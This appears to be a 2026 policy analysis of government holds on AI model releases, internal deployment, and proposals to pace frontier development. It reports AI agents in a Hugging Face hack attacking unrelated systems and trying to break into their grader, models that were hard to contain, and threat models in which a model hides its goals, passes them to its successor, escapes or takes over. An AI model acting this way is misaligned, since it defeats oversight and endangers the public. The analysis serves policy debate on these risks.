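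Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. The order had also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to secure their software. They could presumably use Mythos Preview instead, since Anthropic's other models stayed online.

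GPT-5.6 was the only one of the three cases in which the government stepped in before launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected this to last a couple of weeks, which it did.

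During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after talking with the administration. OpenAI widened the preview to customers worldwide shortly before the launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

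The White House disputes the wording of Engadget's headline. An official told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is the legal position under the voluntary review order of 2 June. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to agree to what the government asked.

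### What defenders did with the time

Six weeks after the limited release, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious (high- or critical-severity) vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

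Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, reproduced the count for bugs of all severities as of 22 May, when 97 of the 1,596 bugs reported in 281 projects had been patched, or 6%.

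Anthropic gives three reasons for the low numbers. Most of the usual 90 days between discovering a flaw and making it public had not yet passed, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were so overloaded that some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, so fixing flaws had become harder than finding them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed that almost nothing had been patched, and he objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures whose details it withheld. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but the evidence is against him. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. His complaint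 about patching is harder to dismiss, because the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Defenders also benefited from a model that anyone could buy. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that who repairs the software matters at least as much as whether defenders have exclusive use of the best model. A head start is meant to prevent attacks, but none of these figures measures how many were prevented.

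The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. On 26 June, 80 days after the limited release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of its new model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. Sol did not produce a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI released it with safeguards, so attackers did not gain everything defenders had. But a company that releases a comparable model without safeguards could end the defenders' advantage while many known flaws are still unpatched.

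### Objections to government approval

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposes any requirement that companies get permission before releasing a model. Daniel Castro made its case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an essay written before the June holds. Castro argues that once a company needs permission, technical decisions become political. He says Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's launches.

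The Fable order supports this fear. By Anthropic's account, the government described the jailbreak only verbally and gave no specific details of its concern in writing. However, the government issued the order under existing export-control powers, so refusing to create an approval system would not have prevented it. Anthropic's framework would limit political interference by holding equally capable models to the same standards and giving developers quick access to the courts. Those limits would help only if the government could not use export controls instead.

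Castro also warns about delay. The FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI companies develop new models in months. The holds of 2026 were far shorter, lasting between 13 days and nine weeks, but no agency was following a procedure set by law. A formal review with deadlines, evidence and appeals could well take longer.

Castro adds that American rules would not stop foreign companies from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic already assumes that others will catch up when it argues for a head start. Foreign releases would therefore limit how long a hold stays useful, but a short one could still help. Castro would rather see the government strengthen weak cybersecurity and give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with companies. Defenders did much of that security work during the Mythos hold, so a hold can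 work alongside the policy he prefers.

Castro's comparison of AI models with speech is less convincing. The United States generally punishes harmful speech after publication rather than requiring approval beforehand, and he thinks AI should be treated the same way. But a book can at most explain to a reader how to find flaws and attack them, while Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic first described, and wrote many of the attacks on them, without human guidance.

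Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA for decades, takes the comparison with drugs more seriously. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because the regulator can refuse approval, companies have a reason to test more thoroughly than they otherwise would.

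They also note that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments, and little from the decision itself. This complicates the claim that a hold of a few weeks is a small burden. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. The 13-day GPT-5.6 hold doesn't include any of this earlier work, though the companies would have done some of it anyway.

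Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits AI badly in several ways. For example, a drug is a particular molecule, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report whenever a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or that has materially weaker safeguards. This rule is workable for developers, but it doesn't cover changes that customers make.

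Risk is also harder to measure for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability from trials. AI could cause harms that nobody has thought of, and testers tend to look for the ones they have imagined. Similarly, bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The Fable dispute shows that regulators and developers can disagree even about a known problem. The industry had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Such a scale would give regulators clearer grounds for a decision, though only for one kind of risk.

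Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves that approval regulation is impossible for AI. Better tests could make the risks easier to measure. Large training runs also need so much computing power that data center operators could notice them, which would make it harder for a company to develop a model in secret.

The most important objection to using release as the checkpoint is that an AI model can be dangerous before it is released. There is little danger of anyone stealing and using a drug that never reaches the market, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate a large data center. Anthropic's framework addresses this risk through security requirements for model weights and training systems, but does not make training subject to approval.

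Besides theft, a developer's internal use of a model also poses a risk before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its staff used Mythos Preview widely. The most concerning behavior emerged only after the review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Staff had been using it for six weeks by the limited release on 7 April.

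## The case against delaying release alone

In those six weeks, Anthropic's staff could already use Mythos Preview to work on the models that would replace it. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), AI forecaster Eli Lifland argues that this kind of use matters more than the launch that follows it. He wrote the piece around the end of June, when the public had access to neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. He tentatively advises against delaying a public release unless development and internal deployment slow down too.

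### How a model shapes its successor

Lifland is mainly concerned that an AI system will take power, either in pursuit of goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. He describes the route to either disaster as a loop. A company finishes a model and uses it for AI research before the public can use it, and the model helps build a more capable one. The company then releases the new model. If the new model is both able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for AI research, and the loop starts again.

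In this account the takeover follows a public release, but Lifland argues that the new model got its goals earlier, from the model that built it. Once an AI system does all of a company's research, it is in a strong position to pass on its own goals, or a hidden loyalty to a few people. A safety check just before release would then have to detect those goals in a system that is more capable than its builder and may be good at hiding them.

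He illustrates the timing with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025. A system called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, with goals the company did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, but a safety test that year would come more than two years too late to prevent it.

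This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to pause only once AGI exists and can help with safety work. According to Lifland, that AGI may already have goals that make its help untrustworthy.

Lifland grants that never releasing a model that is able to take over would help in principle, because a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside the company than after release. He doubts this would work in practice. The model might behave well in tests, so that nobody sees a reason to hold it back, or it might outmaneuver the people who want to. The company might feel pressure from competitors to launch. The model could also escape, or a thief could copy its weights.

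This argument concerns systems much more capable than Mythos Preview. While people still design most of the experiments and check the results, they have several chances to notice a problem with a new model, including a test before release. The argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

### What a wide gap costs

The loop shows at most that delaying release does too little. To show that it does harm, Lifland also has to argue that a wide gap between internal and public models is dangerous in itself. He gives three reasons. AI may advance faster than the rest of society can understand it and react. The company, perhaps with a few officials, has abilities that nobody else has. And outsiders can't use the best models for work that would make the transition safer, such as alignment research or tools that help people reason and coordinate.

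METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* put the best internal models only about two months ahead of the best public ones on average, according to a passage that Pistillo quotes. If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, a two-month lead gives the internal models a horizon 1.5 times as long as that of the public ones. If progress sped up so that the horizon doubled every 55 days, the same lead would give the internal models a horizon 2.1 times as long.

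In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow in months as well. He points out that a public launch takes classifiers, user interfaces, legal work, arrangements with cloud providers and extra training in tasks such as making slides, none of which speeds up AI research. Launches may also become unpopular once new models start to replace office workers, and a company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. This last incentive is less certain than Patel suggests, since companies need revenue to pay for computing power, and Anthropic now has shareholders to answer to.

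By late November, some people inside the companies were discussing a permanent gap between internal and released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. One idea was to keep the models internal and give outsiders the benefits through narrower products for business, science or mathematics.

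If Lifland is right, keeping the models internal is the worst of these options, because the loop keeps running and nobody outside the company can watch it. The sources also told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. That is at least as good a reason to avoid using them for research as to avoid selling them. Keeping a model unreleased also doesn't confine the damage to the company. Unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

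An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That response doesn't address internal use, although OpenAI's chief scientist had separately proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

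Anthropic's statement is close to Lifland's view, but the company's policy only partly follows it. After the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic's rules would let researchers use a new model to improve the next one, even if customers still had to wait months for it.

### Release first, research second

In a footnote, Lifland proposes that companies reverse the usual order for models that can do all or nearly all of AI research, releasing each model to the public before using it for such research internally. He accepts that internal use could help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but he would rather the model were first used where the stakes are lower. A model that is too dangerous to use anywhere may also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

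Patel has suggested much the same idea as an amendment to Amodei's proposed waiting period. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), likewise wants companies to use only publicly released models for internal research. Using a METR chart, Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September, or 5.4 points after accounting for the weeks when Fable 5 was off the market.

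Patel's rule would tie the delay in internal use to the delay in public release, so a company could no longer hold back a model from customers while its own research went on as before. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and needs until 1 June to build safeguards for the public. Under a simple 90-day wait, its researchers could use the model from the end of May. Under Patel's rule, they would have to wait until the end of August, and each further week of release delay would add a week to their wait.

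Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public must also be too dangerous to use for building its successor, because the problems a company has to solve for a public launch are a subset of those it has to solve for research. This goes too far, because a public model has to withstand strangers who try to trick it into helping with a weapon, and a company's own researchers have no such aim. The jailbreak that led the government to act against Fable 5 is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage Anthropic's training runs. Patel is more convincing about monitoring. If a company's monitors can't catch a user building a weapon, they may well miss a model hiding a flaw in its successor's training data.

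The rule doesn't depend on the subset claim. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the case as taking the smaller risk before the larger one. Three months of public use would reveal faults that a company's own tests had missed.

### What the law can see

No law in force would require anything like this. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that leave internal use largely outside regulators' view.

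The first is scope ambiguity, which includes the undefined word "extensively" in the state laws and Europe's untested research exemptions.

Static compliance criteria leave another gap. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but a company can retrain an internal system every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. A system that the company assessed in January could be very different by March, even if no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. The company itself decides which changes are large enough, and the quarterly summaries may be out of date.

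Finally, customers, journalists and competitors all examine a public model, while regulators learn about an internal one mostly from its developer. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site. Whistleblowers could provide some of the missing information. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks, but New York's law has no equivalent protection.

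Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act could apply even when a foreign company runs a system abroad, if staff in the EU use its output. To work out which research is exempt, he borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and work aimed at a product. A company would probably be exempt if it built a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw, but would not be if it used AI to run its chips more efficiently.

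The Code of Practice also commits its signatories to proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. On paper, this comes closer than any of the other texts to what Lifland wants, because it covers training and internal use as well as release. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company that wants to proceed can usually conclude that the risks are acceptable.

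In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) also wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses. It is less clear how to enforce them. One penalty Kwon and Casper list is to restrict a company's public releases until its internal use complies. Anthropic's framework relies on a similar ban. A company that ignored the ban's purpose and accepted the lost sales could keep using its best model while everyone else waited, which is the situation Lifland warns against. The threat may still work, since few companies could give up new products for long.

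Lifland is wary of existing laws too, because the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all attach reporting duties to public release. He also worries that making developers liable for harm would lead them to postpone launches and continue their work internally, where he thinks a model causes no direct harm. He says such policies may do more harm than good, but he is far from confident. The reporting duties seem a minor concern, as none of them requires a company to wait. The Hugging Face hack is a counterexample to his liability argument, since a developer could be liable for what an unreleased model does to other people's systems.

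### If misuse is the main danger

Anyone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI has good reason to reject Lifland's advice, at least for short delays. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious users or mass adoption. Lifland himself thinks delaying the first models with real potential for catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the risk in the short term.

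He doesn't put Mythos Preview in that group, and tentatively believes Anthropic should have released it soon after training. His standard is a global catastrophe. Attackers could badly damage hospitals or banks and still fall far short of that, so delaying the release probably prevented some harm, even if it did nothing about the risk of a takeover.

Lifland finds the effect on misuse over one to five years unclear. With gradual releases, people learn what the models can do and more defenders can use them. Beyond five years, he expects the worst dangers to come from technologies that superintelligence invents, in which case how well society had handled AI in general would matter more than whether it had patched particular software. He thinks biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests while hindering defenders less.

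He even describes an opposing strategy that might be the best protection against misuse for years. Companies would always keep public models well behind their most capable ones, so that defenders with early access stayed far ahead of attackers. This would be expensive and take discipline, and if a company abandoned it, the public would face a sudden jump in AI ability with little preparation.

People can misuse a model even if its developer has not released it. Thieves could copy it, as Carpenter and Ezell warned, and METR adds that employees could misuse it. A more capable internal model is also a more attractive target, while competition discourages slow and expensive security, as Kwon and Casper note. Stolen weights come without the classifiers that screen a public model's prompts. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to delay release briefly under strong security, but a weak reason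 to keep models internal permanently.

### Rivals and stronger rules

Lifland thinks the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Rivals can use a released model to automate their research or train their models on its answers, which brings more capable AI sooner and shrinks the leader's advantage. He guesses that the benefits outweigh this downside, and suggests safeguards that stop customers from using a model for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun to try.

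Those safeguards would undercut part of his own case. The ability to do AI research drives his loop, and a public model that refused such work would leave that ability to the company alone. The safeguards could also block outside safety researchers, whose work often resembles capability research.

Lifland finds it very possible that release holds will lead to stronger rules, because a government that has learned to delay launches might go on to delay internal use or training. He asks people who support holds for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. Events in 2026 loosely fit this idea. The order against Fable 5 also cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, and Amodei went from proposing release tests in June to calling for slower development in September. But faster progress in AI could explain Amodei's shift just as well.

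### Whether trusted access is enough

If selected outsiders could supply most of the benefits of a public release, delaying the release would do much less harm. Lifland guesses that they can't, but it depends on the benefit.

A few dozen well-chosen partners achieved a lot in finding software flaws. Trusted access can be better than public release for judging what a model can do. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, which ordinary customers may never see.

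The public learns less from this than the evaluator does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models for this assessment.

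Outside review can also be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double.

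Public awareness doesn't always require public access, however. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview when it announced the hold. Amodei based his call for binding rules on that model's capabilities, and it changed the policy debate within two months even though hardly anyone could use it. This counts against Lifland's claim that a hold leaves society less prepared, but it happened because Anthropic chose to publish. If a company said nothing about its best model, the public would know much less.

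Trusted access does least to reduce the concentration of power. It extends the advantage from one company to perhaps 200 organizations, but that company has picked them and can withdraw their access. It also has no effect on the loop, since Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos Preview to build its successor no matter how many partners had access.

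## The case for slowing development itself

Rules on research, training or internal use could weaken that loop, and by mid-2026 many people inside the AI companies wanted governments to be able to impose them. On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and nobody could say how much that would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

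*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked only for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, so people who doubted that it was necessary yet could sign too. They turned to the government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, leaders across the industry thought a slowdown might soon be needed, but no company could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

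Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The second is the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

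Amodei also explains why he did not support the pause others proposed in 2023. Models then could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom advises pausing late for the same reason, but he would wait for AGI, while Amodei thinks current models are already capable enough to make the extra time worthwhile.

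Amodei's November essay turns this into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Lifland quote them at length:

- A company would assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
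- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable new model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days at first.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. This is a large change from Anthropic's June framework, which relied on disclosure for training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University,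 told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### Limits on computing power

The principles combine several ways of slowing development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts such measures into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI research, safety gates stop development until a company meets a safety standard, and speed limits cap progress over a given time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety legislation in general. Someone who opposes detailed safety standards could still want slower progress, because passing a law can take longer than building the next model, and security teams may still be dealing with one model's abilities when a freely downloadable equivalent appears.

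The research compute cap is the most fully worked-out input limit. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version in which a company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who ran it, for how long, and on which model and data. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

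Capability work includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. A job counts if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean illustrate the effect with an invented company:

| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
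| Capability research and training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The chips keep running, and most of the freed computing power goes to customers, who get about 2.7 times as much as before. The company could use the extra computing power to serve more people or raise usage limits. Larsen and Dean suggest a stricter cap of 15%, which they estimate would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year.

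A cap has little effect if a company can hide what it does. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to cheat: mislabeling jobs that the auditor can see, and running jobs on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Nearly every other pacing rule has the same weakness. During a waiting period, for example, a company could run the restricted model on undeclared chips, or have an outside customer do the research and hand over the results.

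Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap could actually use 21%. This would be a serious breach, but still less than a third of what the hypothetical company used without a cap. Nobody has run such an audit against a company trying to defeat it.

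Lifland prefers a cap to a delay that applies only to large training runs. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while a run is on hold, the next run can use all the improvements at once, and thieves could steal them in the meantime. Anthropic postponed pretraining but let smaller-scale research continue, so its delay has this problem to some degree.

### A minimum share for customers

A government could also limit capability research indirectly, by setting minimum shares of computing power for other uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the open letter, suggests that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

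Slowing development is almost the opposite of delaying a release. Research slows down, but people can keep using every model already on the market, and companies still earn money from them. The industry might therefore accept it more readily than a pause. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers anyway.

If the minimum were 100%, frontier training would stop. The AI Futures Project offers this as an emergency measure that needs almost no preparation. A company could still stockpile training data beforehand, and its engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

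Companies could also use their customer business to get around limits on research. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models, and the firm would look like an ordinary customer to an auditor. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree to do neither, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations. Larsen and Dean would count serving customers as capability work if it feeds into training.

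It is harder to decide what counts toward the 25% for safety, because much AI research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A regulator who had to sort such projects would depend on the company's own description of them. The AI Futures Project would avoid the sorting by requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company could still use that share for capability research, but its competitors would get the results for free.

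But companies may keep their best algorithms out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they use. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, to limit the loss if companies misuse it, and allowing auditors to approve some redactions. The compute cap instead counts all mixed research as capability work. This is simpler to enforce, but safety researchers whose work might make a model more capable would have to compete with everyone else for the capped computing power.

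Computing power for safety research can come from customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that makes this choice, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In this model, if developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those achieved by the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

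This challenges the case for slowing down, because nearly all of the benefit in the model comes from more safety research. That research would also take computing power away from customers, which conflicts with a customer minimum. However, the model's regulator limits how long any capability can be delayed, which rules out the slowdowns of many years that some advocates want. The result also depends on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured for future systems.

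### Waiting periods and speed limits

The waiting period is meant to stop what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which then builds its own, without human intervention or understanding. AI could not do this in November 2026, but he thought it might soon, and it was already speeding up AI development. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

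The waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit, works more like an input limit because it temporarily withholds the most capable AI researcher. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen it substantially, and the AI Futures Project suggests nine months. With a wait that long, the public could often use a model before the company's researchers did, which is the order Lifland and Patel favor.

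The rule would have the greatest effect if AI sped up research dramatically. If AI contributed little, researchers would lose little by using an older model, so people who doubt rapid self-improvement have less reason to object. Waiting would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass on its own goals.

Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by giving its researchers a series of small upgrades, none of them significant alone. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define the rule to prevent this. Under a six-month lag, researchers could use only AI that was no more capable than what the company had six months earlier, however many upgrades it had made since.

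Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. elifland and romeo compare compute caps with waiting periods and find caps about as good or slightly better. They would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period slows it more as AI takes over more of the work.

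A speed limit in Leicht's sense would restrict progress directly, for example by capping how much a company's best internal model could improve in a year. That requires a good measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with some tests kept secret. A company could train its models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could check its records for such training, or briefly train a model on the tested tasks to see whether its score jumps. The group would use the scores to adjust the compute shares, so an error would do less harm than under a strict limit.

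A longer minimum interval between frontier releases is a borderline case. The AI Futures Project lists public deployment among the things a pacing rule could act on, and longer intervals would give legislators and security teams more time to adjust to each model. But as with any release delay, experiments, training and internal use could all continue. If a company that releases a model every three months had to wait six, each new model would, on METR's trend, have a time horizon about 3.2 times as long as the last one's, instead of 1.8 times. The public would get the same progress in bigger jumps, and the company's staff could be almost six months ahead of the public just before each launch.

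A rule that sets the interval between model launches would slow development only indirectly, for example if lower sales left companies with less money for research. To limit capability progress directly, lawmakers would have to set the interval between training runs instead, and also limit the research done between runs.

### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei's fifth principle is a safety gate, which would require a company to show that its safeguards are good enough before it trains or deploys a model above a capability threshold. The usual way to show this is with a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, which outsiders can review.

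The AI Futures Project described a detailed version in its post on US pacing. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's operations over a coming period, and the government would average their estimates and set a ceiling. In the group's example, moving at full speed from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work is assumed to take 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Safety cases might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group puts the average risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

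The group itself says this is an enormous risk. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk the longer it lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a takeover. If caution stretched those 18 months to 30, the chance would rise to about 60%, so the ceiling would have to fall as development slowed to keep the total risk from rising.

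Gates do have advantages over a fixed cap. If a company catches a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it should withdraw the model, but a cap only makes the model work more slowly. A gate also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs that cost more to run. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but that time would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project called a well-run system of risk ceilings its best guess at the ideal.

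By November the group was arguing against relying on such a system now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a magic box that always shows whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. He thinks blocking only the dangerous deployments would be a mistake even with the box, and compares waiting for the danger point to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms before it had built anything dangerous. A promise to stop later is also less believable than a costly slowdown today, which matters for negotiations with other countries.

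No such box exists. Westover's other main argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. He expects that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Unreliable assessments could also delay a safe model for too long.

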